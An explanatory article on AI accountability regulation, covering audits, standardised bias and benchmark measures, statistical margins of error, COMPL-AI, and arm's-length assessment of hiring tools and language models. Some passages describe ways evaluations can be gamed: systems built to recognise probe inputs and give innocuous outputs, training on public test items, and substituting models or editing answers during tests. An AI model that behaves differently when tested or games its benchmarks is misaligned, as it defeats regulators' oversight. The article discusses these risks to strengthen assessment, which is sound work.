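# Standardised measures and automated assessments in AI accountability regulation

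## What are standardised measures, automated assessments and bespoke audits?

AI accountability means making the organisations that build and use AI systems answer for the risks and harms of those systems. To do this, a regulator needs evidence, such as whether a hiring tool turns away qualified women or a lending model charges some borrowers more than others with the same finances. The regulator can have an outside specialist examine each system in its own setting, or have every developer report results on the same defined tests. Many schemes combine the two, and people who write about them use the terms loosely.

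### Accountability as a chain

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, which Goodman (2024) drafted, described accountability as "a chain of inputs linked to consequences". The chain starts with information: documentation of how a developer built a system, disclosures to buyers and the public, and access for outsiders to examine the system. Evaluators use this information in audits, performance tests and red-teaming (a structured attempt to find a system's flaws by attacking it). Their findings can lead to consequences from a court, a regulator or customers who switch to another supplier.

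Each link depends on the others. If a developer publishes a full account of its training data but nobody tests the system or acts on the result, the developer has not been held accountable. Gaps in information also weaken accountability. Goodman gives the example of an employer that buys a hiring tool and needs to know whether the people in its training data resemble the employer's own applicants. The developer (the organisation that built the tool) knows what the data contained, the deployer (the organisation that uses it) knows who applies, and an evaluator may need information from both.

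Tests and audits are therefore in the middle of the chain, and a test result, good or bad, changes little by itself. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* likewise concludes from early audits of hiring software that auditing alone will not produce accountability.

Goodman's report grew out of a public consultation. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) asked which policies would support audits, assessments and certifications of AI systems. It contained 34 questions and drew more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals and about 175 from organisations. Of the organisations, about 48% were companies or trade associations, 37% advocacy groups and 15% academic or other research bodies.

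### Four terms that answer different questions

A **bespoke audit** is an examination that an outside auditor designs for one system and its setting, usually with access to documents, staff and the system's internals. It can cover a wide range of questions. Goodman would have the auditor ask whether the system suits its actual use, whether its data are good enough, and whether someone with real authority who did not build the system has reviewed it.

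A **standardised measure** is a defined method of assessing one aspect of an AI system, with fixed data, procedure and scoring, so that results can be compared across systems. The US standards agency NIST has run such tests on commercial facial recognition software since 2002. Because many developers' algorithms went through the same programme, NIST could show that differences in accuracy by race or gender were a common problem, which an audit of a single product could not have shown.

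In an **automated assessment**, software gives an AI system inputs and scores the outputs without a person judging each case. A **self-assessment** is an assessment that the developer or deployer carries out and reports itself.

These terms overlap. "Standardised" describes how a test is designed, "automated" describes how it runs, and "self-assessment" describes who runs it. A developer that uses a script to run a standard test on its own product is doing a standardised, automated self-assessment, and an outside auditor may use the same script as part of a bespoke audit. Who sees the result and what happens next depend on a contract or a law, not on which of these terms applies.

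| | Who designs the test? | Who runs it? | Who sees the result? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke audit | An outside auditor, for one system | The same auditor | The client; others if the contract or a law provides for it | Findings and advice; penalties only if a rule attaches them |
| Standardised measure | A regulator, standards body or research group, once for many systems | Developer, auditor or regulator | Depends on the reporting rule | Comparison between systems; pass or fail only if someone sets a threshold |
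| Automated assessment | Whoever writes the software | Software, under the control of a developer or an assessor | Whoever operates the software, then anyone they tell | Anything from a bug fix to a refused licence |
| Self-assessment | The developer or deployer, unless a rule prescribes the method | The developer or deployer | Its own staff first, and often nobody else | Internal changes; outside consequences only if someone can demand the result |

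### One hiring tool, examined three ways

Pymetrics, a company that used machine learning to recommend job candidates to employers, tested its own models and then let outsiders check the work. Both checks used the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection. The tester divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.36 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72, which is below the threshold of 0.8. The rule is a rough screen because a few people can change the result when groups are small. If a tool selects ten of 20 applicants from one group and seven of 20 from another, the ratio is 0.7, although the difference is only three people. Legal challenges generally call for tests of statistical significance as well.

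The self-assessment took place before any employer received a model. According to *Algorithm Audits*, the audit team's own summary of its work, pymetrics said that it checked each candidate model against the four-fifths rule and retrained it if necessary until it complied. The company had the data and the code to do this, and it could fix a bad model before employers used it to reject anyone. But employers and rejected applicants had only the company's word that it ran the check and that its software calculated the results correctly. Even if the check was done correctly, a model that passes on the developer's test data may fail on a particular employer's applicants.

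An automated test by an outsider would need much less from the company. The assessor would feed a file of applicant profiles to the tool through the interface that customers use, and software would compute the selection rates and the ratio. Testers call this black-box access because the assessor sees only the tool's inputs and outputs, not its code. The assessor could repeat the test after every update, and could use the same file on rival products if they take the same kind of input. Hiring tools often do not, since one that scores video interviews, for example, cannot process written answers. The assessor could also conclude from a ratio of 0.72 that the tool favours men, but could not tell why.

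For the bespoke audit, a team at Northeastern University led by Christo Wilson examined the service in the summer of 2020. They mainly wanted to find out whether the source code faithfully carried out the four-fifths check that pymetrics described in its documentation, which black-box testing could not establish. The audit was narrow because it took the company's chosen rule as given. A wider audit might have examined whether the recommended candidates went on to do the job well, or how recruiters used the scores. An auditor with that freedom who found an odd pattern at one employer could ask for that employer's records and interview its staff.

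### Why "audit" means so many things

People often use "audit", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties organisation in Washington. This is partly because they want different things from the exercise. One person may ask for an audit to confirm that a company has set up the risk-management system that EU law requires, for which a checklist and a reasonably independent reader may be enough. Another may want evidence of unequal outcomes that would stand up in a discrimination case, which requires different methods and a different auditor.

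A second reason is the lack of agreed rules. In financial accounting, the word "audit" implies a known body of standards. The accounting firm PwC told NTIA that without such standards, people cannot tell from the word how much work the auditor did, what it covered, how much assurance it gives or whether the auditor was qualified. PwC has an interest in the matter because it sells audits, but its point is still valid.

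Writers disagree on whether an audit has to be independent. Goodman defines an audit as an independent evaluation of performance or process against transparent criteria. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, also define an audit as independent, but they also discuss "internal audits" by an organisation's own team, which they say outsiders do not regard as credible. This ambiguity can help a company that wants its product to be seen as audited without much effort or expense. In 2023 Goodman and Julia Trehu coined the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system's characteristics, performance or risks.

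### Degrees of independence

Assessments are usually divided into three types. In a first-party assessment the company examines its own product, in a second-party assessment it hires someone to do so, and in a third-party assessment the assessor is more independent of the company. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on who chose the systems to examine, who chose the questions, who decides whether the findings are published, and whether the assessor hopes for more work from this client or similar ones.

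Two audits of hiring software differed in how much they disclosed about the audited company's influence. HireVue, which sold assessments based on video interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. HireVue published the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it, and the report did not state how much influence the company had over the wording of the findings. In the pymetrics audit, the researchers published their contract, protocol and budget. The money was paid to their university as a research grant before they delivered any results, and the contract barred the company from editing or suppressing findings except to protect proprietary information.

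Even so, Bogen places both audits in the middle of the range, and other scholars criticised apparent conflicts of interest in the pymetrics case. Their criticism has some basis. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), which reported the audit, had eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. The paper disclosed this, so readers can take it into account, but the HireVue report gives them much less to assess.

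Greater independence often means less access. Staff inside a company can read the code and speak to the people who wrote it, but they may lack the authority to publish their findings or delay a launch. An independent journalist or academic can ask anything and publish everything, but may have to examine the product from outside. A hired auditor has some access and some independence. The evaluation group METR, which has worked with leading AI laboratories to test their models, has said that nobody should mistake this work for meaningful oversight.

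### The argument over compulsory audits

Goodman recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI systems "as needed", but accepted that requiring audits of all such systems might not yet be feasible, and might have to be delayed, because the supply of auditors and methods was immature. In the accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) wrote more bluntly that agencies "should require independent audits" of high-risk systems, and did not mention delay.

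Much of industry disagreed. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, called mandatory third-party audits premature. The HR Policy Association, which represents employers, opposed them in hiring, arguing that mature and accepted standards for judging bias did not yet exist. Objectors also cited the cost, especially for small firms. The software industry group BSA proposed instead that the law require companies to carry out their own impact assessments. The AI developer Anthropic, however, recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release. The trade union federation AFL-CIO argued that self-certification could not protect workers and consumers.

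Goodman answered the point about auditing's immaturity by arguing that a legal requirement would speed up the field's growth. This prediction is plausible, since few people train for a profession without clients, but requiring audits before the methods are ready may also produce many poor ones. Several of Goodman's recommendations built on President Biden's order of October 2023. Verma and colleagues recount that President Trump signed an order in January 2025 that revoked AI policies seen as barriers to innovation and called for a review of measures taken under Biden's order.

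### A shared test or a tailored one

The employers' complaint about missing standards is an argument for writing some, which raises the choice between a shared test and a tailored one. A shared test is designed once and used by many developers. Buyers can use it to compare products, and a regulator can use it to track one product over the years. The results can also push companies to act. The Gender Shades study compared how often commercial face-analysis products misjudged people's gender, by gender and skin tone. Its researchers credit that single defined metric with pushing three major providers to cut the disparities substantially.

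Agreeing on a method in advance also avoids disputes later. When an outside monitor reviewed the lending company Upstart, the two sides reached an impasse over how to decide whether a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy existed, because they disagreed about how the measurements should treat statistical uncertainty.

A fixed test finds only the problems its designers thought to look for. Bogen sorts assessments by scope, from open-ended exploration of possible harms, to checks against a set list of risks, to close study of one harm, to measurement with a single defined metric. Exploration can reveal a problem that nobody foresaw, but its results are hard to compare and easy for a company to dispute. A metric is clear and comparable, but if it captures the underlying concern badly, developers may improve the number without fixing the problem. Scope is separate from independence, since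 a company can run a precise test on itself and an outsider can do open-ended exploration.

Regulators can combine standardised measures with bespoke audits. Goodman suggested a common baseline for all systems, with added modules for particular sectors or types of model. Buckley, Grabowicz and colleagues have proposed a scheme that combines standard measures with a public register and full audits. Any such scheme has to settle how much of the assessment can rely on shared tests, and when a result should be referred to an auditor who is free to investigate it further.

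## How is a measure defined so that results can be compared?

A shared test gives comparable results only if everyone who runs it makes the same choices, so a standardised measure specifies those choices in advance. Suppose two laboratories test the same hiring tool for bias. If one counts applicants as selected when the tool shortlists them, and the other only when a recruiter invites them to an interview, their figures will differ.

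Two recent guides set out the choices for language models, the systems behind chatbots. In January 2026, NIST released a draft of one, NIST AI 800-2, for voluntary use. The draft covers tests in which software runs a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule), according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST took comments until 31 March and appears not to have issued a final version since. It has meanwhile moved on to other kinds of test, and in November 2026 it invited comments on a further draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*.

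The second guide, *Best Practice*, came out in July 2026 and builds on the NIST draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote it for outside evaluators who use existing tests. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, so a regulator could adopt the whole procedure and still have to decide which scores are good enough.

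### From a legal duty to a score

Turning a legal aim into a number takes seven steps: naming the property, defining it as something a tester can observe, choosing the test items, setting the protocol (how the tester presents the items to the system), setting the scoring rules, computing a statistic and stating its uncertainty.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) turned this duty into a test of language models. The test measures "disclosure of AI presence", defined as denying being human when a user asks. They generated 74 artificial scenarios with yes/no questions, some straightforward and some deliberately misleading, and scored each model by the share of answers in which it denied being human. Qwen1.5-72B, an open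 model, scored 0.73, or 54 out of 74. With so few items, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

The score is easy to compare between models, but it measures whether a model truthfully says it is a machine when asked, not whether people know they are dealing with one, which is the Act's concern. A company may satisfy Article 50 by putting a clear notice above its chat window, even if its model fails the test. A model with a perfect score may never mention that it is a machine until a user asks.

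A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the property it is said to measure. To protect it, the International Network advises evaluators to define the property in writing before testing, list what the definition leaves out, and measure the parts of a compound skill separately. It also advises them to explain why the chosen tasks fit the definition and to compare the test with others of the same property. A test needs external validity as well, which means that its results hold in real use. The disclosure test could fall short here too, because real users are not limited to its 74 prepared ways of asking.

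The Network recommends reading a sample of a benchmark's items by hand, since they may test less than its title suggests. Items should be varied as well as numerous, so that one quirk of wording does not affect them all. They should also be neither too easy nor too hard. If every leading model scores near the top, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Evaluators also have to consider contamination, where test items have leaked into a model's training data.

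A regulator who insists on automated scoring will tend to end up measuring properties that software can score. Software can check a multiple-choice answer far more easily than it can judge whether advice to a patient was considerate. The Network therefore treats automation as a design decision that needs its own justification.

### When identical prompts are unfair

The protocol for testing a language model includes the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers, and whether its safeguards are on. It also includes the company that hosts the model, because hosts can configure the same model differently, and some configurations can reduce its capability. Unless the evaluator records these settings, nobody can repeat the test.

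The International Network holds that evaluators should always grade outputs in the same way, but that whether they should also produce those outputs in the same way, with the same prompt for every model, depends on what they want to know. Suppose a test requires an unusual answer format that one model has not often seen in training. The model may solve the problem but get no marks because it wrote the solution in the wrong form. If a regulator wants to know whether the model could help with a cyberattack, this result is misleading, because a determined attacker would soon find a prompt that worked. To find the limit of what each model can do, the evaluator has to look for a prompt that suits it. But if the aim is to see how products respond to the same ordinary request, the prompt should stay fixed.

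Tailored prompts can be unfair in a different way, since an evaluator may spend a week on one model and an hour on another. The evaluator may also tune a prompt until it happens to suit the test questions. To prevent this, the Network recommends dividing the items into three separate sets: two to five items for initial exploration, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It describes tuning on the final items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. A standardised measure could therefore fix the tuning procedure and the effort allowed for each model, and leave the exact wording of the prompts open.

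Scoring rules can change a result just as much. A model that solves a task on one attempt in five has an average score of 20%. If the rule gives credit when at least one of five attempts succeeds, the model's expected score is 67%. If the rule requires a majority, the expected score is 6%. The at-least-one rule makes sense for a dangerous capability, because an attacker can keep trying. A doctor who will ask only once needs the average or a stricter rule.

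When evaluators can't mark an answer with a simple rule, they often use another language model as the judge. The Network says they should check a representative sample of the judge's marks against human judgements.

### Accuracy

Accuracy, the share of items a system gets right, is the most common statistic in benchmarks. It is simple, but it treats all errors alike. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, a tool that rejects everyone is 90% accurate. An employer who worries about missing good applicants would look at recall, the share of qualified applicants that the tool finds. An employer who wants a short list without weak candidates would look at precision, the share of recommended applicants who are qualified. Improving one often worsens the other, so the definition of a measure for hiring tools has to specify recall, precision or both.

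Accuracy is also a poor measure of consistency. In comments on the NIST draft, researchers at Princeton University called accuracy necessary but insufficient, and urged NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Group statistics compare what happens to different groups of people. One of them, the impact ratio, is the figure that pymetrics checked against the four-fifths rule. Here it is for an invented employer, with each selection rate divided by group A's, the highest:

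| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| B | 300 | 78 | 26% | 0.87 |
| C | 200 | 44 | 22% | 0.73 |

Group C falls below the 0.8 threshold and group B does not. The 95% interval for group C's ratio runs from about 0.54 to 0.99, so the gap is probably not pure chance, but the underlying ratio could easily be above 0.8. At a very large employer, a tool can pass despite a gap that chance could hardly produce. If 30% of 10,000 applicants from one group succeed and 25% of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.83, which is above the threshold.

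The result also depends on how the tester defines the groups. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a tool selects 60 older men, 40 younger men, 40 older women and 60 younger women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 50%, and so do older and younger applicants, so the ratio is 1.0 for both sex and age. If the tester compares the four groups directly, the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.67. The result also depends on which outcome the tester measures. If a fraud filter clears 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of clearance rates is 0.97, but people in the second group are two and a half times as likely to have a payment blocked.

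New York City built a law on hiring tools around the impact ratio, but in US employment cases the ratio is usually only the first step. In *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, which proposes the scheme for standard measures and a public register, Buckley, Byrne and colleagues explain that a plaintiff first points to unequal outcomes and the employer then explains why the business needs the practice. The plaintiff may then propose a less harmful alternative that meets the same need, but plaintiffs rarely have the information to do so. If a register showed three hiring systems of similar accuracy, one with a much larger gap between groups, a plaintiff challenging that system could start with the other two as possible alternatives. However, this kind of liability has lost political support, and an order by President Trump in April 2025 sought to eliminate it.

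A register of this kind would need ratios from tests that run every tool on the same profiles. An employer's own ratio depends on its applicants as well as its software, so a good tool with an unusual set of applicants may look worse than a bad tool with a typical set.

### Input influence

An impact ratio can show a gap but not its cause. Input influence measures estimate how much each piece of information, such as income or postcode, contributed to a system's decision. The best known are SHAP and LIME. SHAP starts from the system's average output and adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, then averages the change each input makes.

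Suppose a lender's model gives applicants 50 points on average. One applicant would score 60 based on her income alone, 40 based on her postcode alone, and 45 based on both. Adding income first raises the score by 10, and postcode then lowers it by 15. In the other order, postcode lowers it by 10 and income raises it by 5. Averaging the two orders gives +7.5 for income and −12.5 for postcode, which together account for the five-point drop from 50 to 45. LIME instead makes many slightly altered copies of the case and fits a simple formula to the system's outputs. Neither method needs access to the system's code.

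Buckley and colleagues propose that regulators compare such figures across companies. If one bank's decisions depend on postcode far more than its rivals' do, the regulator could ask whether it is excluding certain neighbourhoods without good reason. SHAP needs reference data to define "average", so they propose that every company use the same benchmark dataset. Otherwise, two identical models could receive different influence scores. They also propose publishing results for individual cases as well as averages, because averages can be meaningless in some fields. For example, averaging the influence of each pixel over thousands of photographs may produce only a blur.

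These measures have serious weaknesses, some of which Buckley and colleagues acknowledge. Developers can manipulate the results, because both methods test the system with artificial inputs, and a developer can build a system to recognise those inputs and produce innocuous outputs. Explanations may also be less accurate for protected groups, the people the measures are supposed to help. And a regulator cannot tell from a high score for postcode whether the system uses it as a substitute for race or for something legitimate, such as flood risk. Buckley and colleagues say that finding out would require outside auditors to examine how the developer trained the model. Influence scores are therefore better suited to choosing which systems to investigate than to deciding whether one discriminates.

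### How much of a difference is chance?

Suppose model A scores 84% and model B 87% on the same 500 items. Someone who treats the two results as independent samples would calculate the standard error of the difference (its typical size of random error) as

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 500 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 500) ≈ 0.022.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. B leads by three points, so the interval runs from −1.4 to +7.4, and the lead could be due to chance.

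This calculation discards useful information. Both models answered the same questions, and hard questions tend to defeat both. Suppose the detailed results are as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 405 | 15 |
| A wrong | 30 | 50 |

The models differ on only 45 items. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have differed on about 124. Scoring the difference on each item gives +1 for the 30 items that only B got right, −1 for the 15 that only A got right, and 0 for the rest. The average is still three points, but the standard error is √((45/500 − 0.03²) / 500) ≈ 0.013, and the margin shrinks to 2.6 points. The interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6, so B's lead is probably real. Anthropic recommends this paired analysis in its guidance on evaluation statistics.

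When two systems answer the same test questions, comparing their results question by question usually gives a smaller margin of error for the difference between their scores. A regulator can only make this comparison with the results for each question. A register that lists only overall scores, such as 84% and 87%, would leave its readers with the wider margin. Developers could report which numbered questions their systems got right without publishing the questions.

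Language models add another source of error because the same model may answer the same question differently each time. Some variation remains even when the model is set to choose its most likely words, and it can come from how the host's computers process requests together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in paired comparisons, variation in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the results can therefore reveal much smaller differences between models without any new questions.

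The usual formulas are also unreliable for small tests. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the formula above wrongly gives a margin of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the standard method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. That would rule it out for the 74 disclosure scenarios, so the ten-point margin given earlier is only a rough guide. Specialised legal requirements are likely to produce many tests this small.

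### This test, or questions like it?

Even a correctly calculated margin of error can apply to the wrong quantity. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that evaluators often report as one. These are benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the test might have contained.

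The second quantity needs a wider margin than the first, because the selection of questions is a source of error only when other questions are also of interest. The margins for models A and B were the wider kind. A regulator nearly always wants the second quantity, because the public will ask questions other than the benchmark's 500.

NIST's *New Report* summarises tests of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). It explains that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions on the test, but not in generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions in general. The common method of averaging all the marks and applying a simple formula gave uncertainty intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy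 and valid but imprecise for generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues obtained narrower intervals with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together from all the answers. The model requires extra assumptions about how difficulty varies between questions, which evaluators can partly check against the data.

On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A regulator who replaces questions every year therefore cannot rely on expert labels to keep the test equally difficult.

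The method also separated two kinds of failure that an average score hides. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. When reading small tables, the models tended to answer each question consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. When spotting logical fallacies, they more often changed their answers to the same question, so a user would have more reason to ask more than once.

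### COMPL-AI and the parts of a law that resist testing

The disclosure test was part of a much larger attempt to turn the EU AI Act into benchmarks. Guldimann and colleagues, a team from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, collected the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They sorted these under the Act's six ethical principles, translated them into technical properties that researchers already studied, and looked for a benchmark for each property. Every benchmark gave a score between 0 and 1, and the team took a simple average of the scores because the Act does not rank its requirements.

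A 2024 study ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, nine open and three closed. All 12 are now long out of date, so the results are of historical interest. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 for two small models to 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo. All the models scored at least 0.96 on avoiding toxic content, but only 0.37 to 0.63 on fairness.

The averaging method changed which model ranked higher. When the team averaged the results by ethical principle, Yi-34B scored 0.75 and Llama 2-13B scored 0.74, but when they averaged the same results by technical requirement, Yi-34B scored 0.68 and Llama 2-13B scored 0.69. A regulator who publishes a single overall score has to choose the weights, and that is a policy decision even if the score is a plain average.

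Several requirements never became usable tests:

- Human agency and oversight, one of the six principles, produced no test at all. The team concluded that it concerns how people deploy a system and places no technical requirement on the model itself.
- For explainability, they found no adequate tools for explaining a language model's output and no rigorous way to measure how good an explanation is. The Act also asks only for an "appropriate" level, without saying what that is.
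- Corrigibility, which here means how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, had no clear technical definition and depended heavily on the rest of the system.
- The team did devise a test of training data, but could not run it because developers had not released the data.

Some of the tests that did run were also weak. Every model scored 1 on privacy, because the test could only check for a few pieces of personal information that might have been in the training data. The copyright test looked for passages from certain popular books and gave every model a nearly perfect score. The interpretability test measured whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right. This is useful to know, but a model's confidence can be accurate even when users have no idea how it reached an answer. Perfect scores in a public register could easily reassure people about risks that nobody had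 properly tested.

Guldimann and colleagues acknowledged that their scores could not establish legal compliance until official standards existed. They intended the suite for developers' self-assessment, not as a public ranking, but the project has since added a public leaderboard. By March 2026, the project page, *COMPL-AI* (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), described a second version in progress, with harder benchmarks and plans to cover the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The developers had rebuilt the suite on Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The page listed 27 tests, nine of them for general capabilities and none for explainability, corrigibility, privacy or copyright.

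The developers warn against comparing scores from the two versions, even on a benchmark with the same name. For instance, the first version often used the probabilities that a model assigned to each multiple-choice answer, while the second has the model write its answer. Any official measure will need similar updates, so a register has to record the version beside every score. A regulator would have to run some systems on both the old and new versions to track progress across an update.

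### Different uses need different measures

COMPL-AI tested models in isolation, but the same number can mean different things in different settings. Buckley and colleagues argue that regulators should choose measures for each intended use. A strong link between race and selection suggests unfairness in hiring, but it may be justified in a programme that offers extra care to the sickest patients. They cite research in which people of colour had worse health than others with the same healthcare spending, so a tool that selected equal shares of each group could leave out some of those who needed care most. Applying the four-fifths rule there would penalise a better tool because it selected unequal shares.

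Results also depend on the conditions of use. A developer of self-driving cars may report more miles between crashes than human drivers manage, but people also drive in snow and heavy rain, when an automated system may be switched off. A fair measure would count miles in conditions typical of human driving.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) takes the idea further by giving organisations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own objectives. This should produce more relevant evidence, but two companies that design their own assessments may end up with no measure in common. Buckley and colleagues would avoid this problem by having a regulator keep a catalogue with a fixed set of measures for each use. All developers of hiring tools would report the same measures, which would differ from those for medical tools. If an employer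 used a general-purpose model to rank applicants, the model might need both the tests for general-purpose models and those for hiring tools.

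## How does an automated assessment at arm's length work?

In an arm's-length assessment, the assessor holds the questions, the developer holds the system, and they exchange only questions and answers. This lets a regulator apply the measures it has chosen for a particular use without having to trust the developer's own report. The developer also doesn't have to trust the regulator with a copy of the system, which may be its most valuable property.

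### A test session, step by step

Buckley and colleagues outline a session in which a server questions the developer's system over the internet. The regulator runs the server or appoints someone else to do so. For a hiring tool, it could go like this:

1. The developer registers the tool, receives an identifier for it and gets permission to start a session.
2. The developer declares which inputs the tool expects, such as qualifications, years of experience and postcode.
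3. The developer's software connects to the assessor's server, which sends an applicant profile. The profile may be real or synthetic.
4. The tool returns a decision, such as "shortlist" or "reject", and the server sends the next profile.
5. After the last profile, software on the server scores the answers, for example by computing an impact ratio.
6. The regulator stores the result in a register under the tool's identifier and decides how much of it to publish.

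The developer opens the connection, so it does not have to let outsiders into its network. But it must write software that converts each profile into the form its tool requires.

Buckley and colleagues recommend telling developers the goals and structure of a test but not its content. They take this rule from SAIL-ON, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that studied how AI systems cope with unexpected changes. A team might know, for example, that its system would play a board game whose rules could change, but not which rule or when. If the team knew the change in advance, it could program a response, and the test would no longer measure the system's ability to adapt. An assessor could test a hiring tool this way by including some applicants with very unusual careers and checking whether the tool becomes less confident about them.

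### What the developer has to reveal

The developer keeps its code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private, but it reveals the list of inputs. For example, a lender that declares postcode as an input tells the regulator that its model may use postcode. The developer also reveals the system's answer to each of the assessor's questions. A competitor who obtained many thousands of these answers could train an imitation of the system, so the developer has a legitimate interest in how the assessor stores them.

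Answers alone seldom show why a system behaves as it does, and they do not show which system produced them. A developer could connect a better model than the one it sells, or have staff correct the answers before returning them. The tested model can also differ from the product without any deceit. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% with a low computing budget and 88% with a high one on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test series from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. A version that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting, so a buyer who relied on the preview's score would have expected too much.

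It is sometimes unclear what counts as "the system" being assessed. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, filters blocked some prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. On difficult science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the prompts that Fable 5 refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Each score was right for some customers, because those who used the model through its programming interface could choose whether to use the fallback. A standardised measure therefore has to specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the product with its filters and fallbacks. An assessor can then buy access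 as an ordinary customer and repeat some of the questions to check that the product matches the system that was tested.

### Three scores to compare

Buckley and colleagues propose dividing the test items into a public set and a confidential set of the same kind. Developers use the public set to assess themselves, and the assessor repeats that test. Only the assessor uses the confidential set. Buckley and colleagues would forbid developers to train on the public items but accept that nobody can enforce this directly.

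This arrangement produces three scores. Here they are for three invented tools, with 1,000 items in each set:

| | Developer's own score, public items | Assessor's score, public items | Assessor's score, confidential items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Tool B | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| Tool C | 92% | 80% | 79% |

Tool A's scores are consistent. The public and confidential sets contain different items, so the formula for independent samples applies. The difference between 91% and 90% is within the margin of error, which is about 2.6 percentage points. The 92% and 91% scores come from two runs on the same items. If the tool always gives the same answer to the same input, at least ten answers have changed and someone should find out why. If it is a language model, its answers may vary between runs. For example, if it got 30 items right only in the developer's run and 20 right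 only in the assessor's, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points, and a one-point gap would be unremarkable. The regulator can accept the developer's score on this measure.

For Tool B, the assessor reproduced the developer's score, but the tool scored 13 points lower on confidential items. The margin of error is about 3.1 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the two sets are equally hard, the public score overstates how well the tool handles new cases, and the register should give more prominence to the 78% score on confidential items. The gap would not prove that the developer cheated. The developer may have trained on the public items deliberately, or collected them by accident with other web material. Its engineers may also have made many small design choices by checking which option raised the public score.

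The confidential items may also be harder. To find out, the assessor can run several unrelated tools on both sets. If all their scores drop by about 13 points, the items are the likely cause. If only Tool B's score drops, the regulator has good reason to ask how the developer trained the tool.

ARC Prize uses a similar comparison when it verifies outside researchers' submissions. It accepts a score only if the public and hidden results are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the sets differ in difficulty. Tool B's 13-point gap would be acceptable only on ARC-AGI-3. But the public tasks in ARC-AGI-3 are harder than the hidden ones, so a system that wasn't tuned to the public tasks should score higher on the hidden ones, and a 13-point drop should raise more suspicion there than on the other versions. A regulator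 would do better to set separate limits for drops and rises from the public score to the hidden score.

The problem with Tool C is the developer's reported score. The assessor's two scores agree, so there is no sign that the tool memorised the public items. But the developer's score on those items is 12 points higher than the assessor's, and the margin of error would be only about three points even if the two runs had used unrelated samples. The regulator could justifiably withhold the 92% from the register and ask for the developer's logs, settings and model version. The developer may have invented the score, but there are several innocent explanations.

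The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can affect the model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The software developer Simon Willison reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's reasoning between requests. A developer who claimed 99.9% and an assessor who measured 62.7% could therefore both be reporting accurately.

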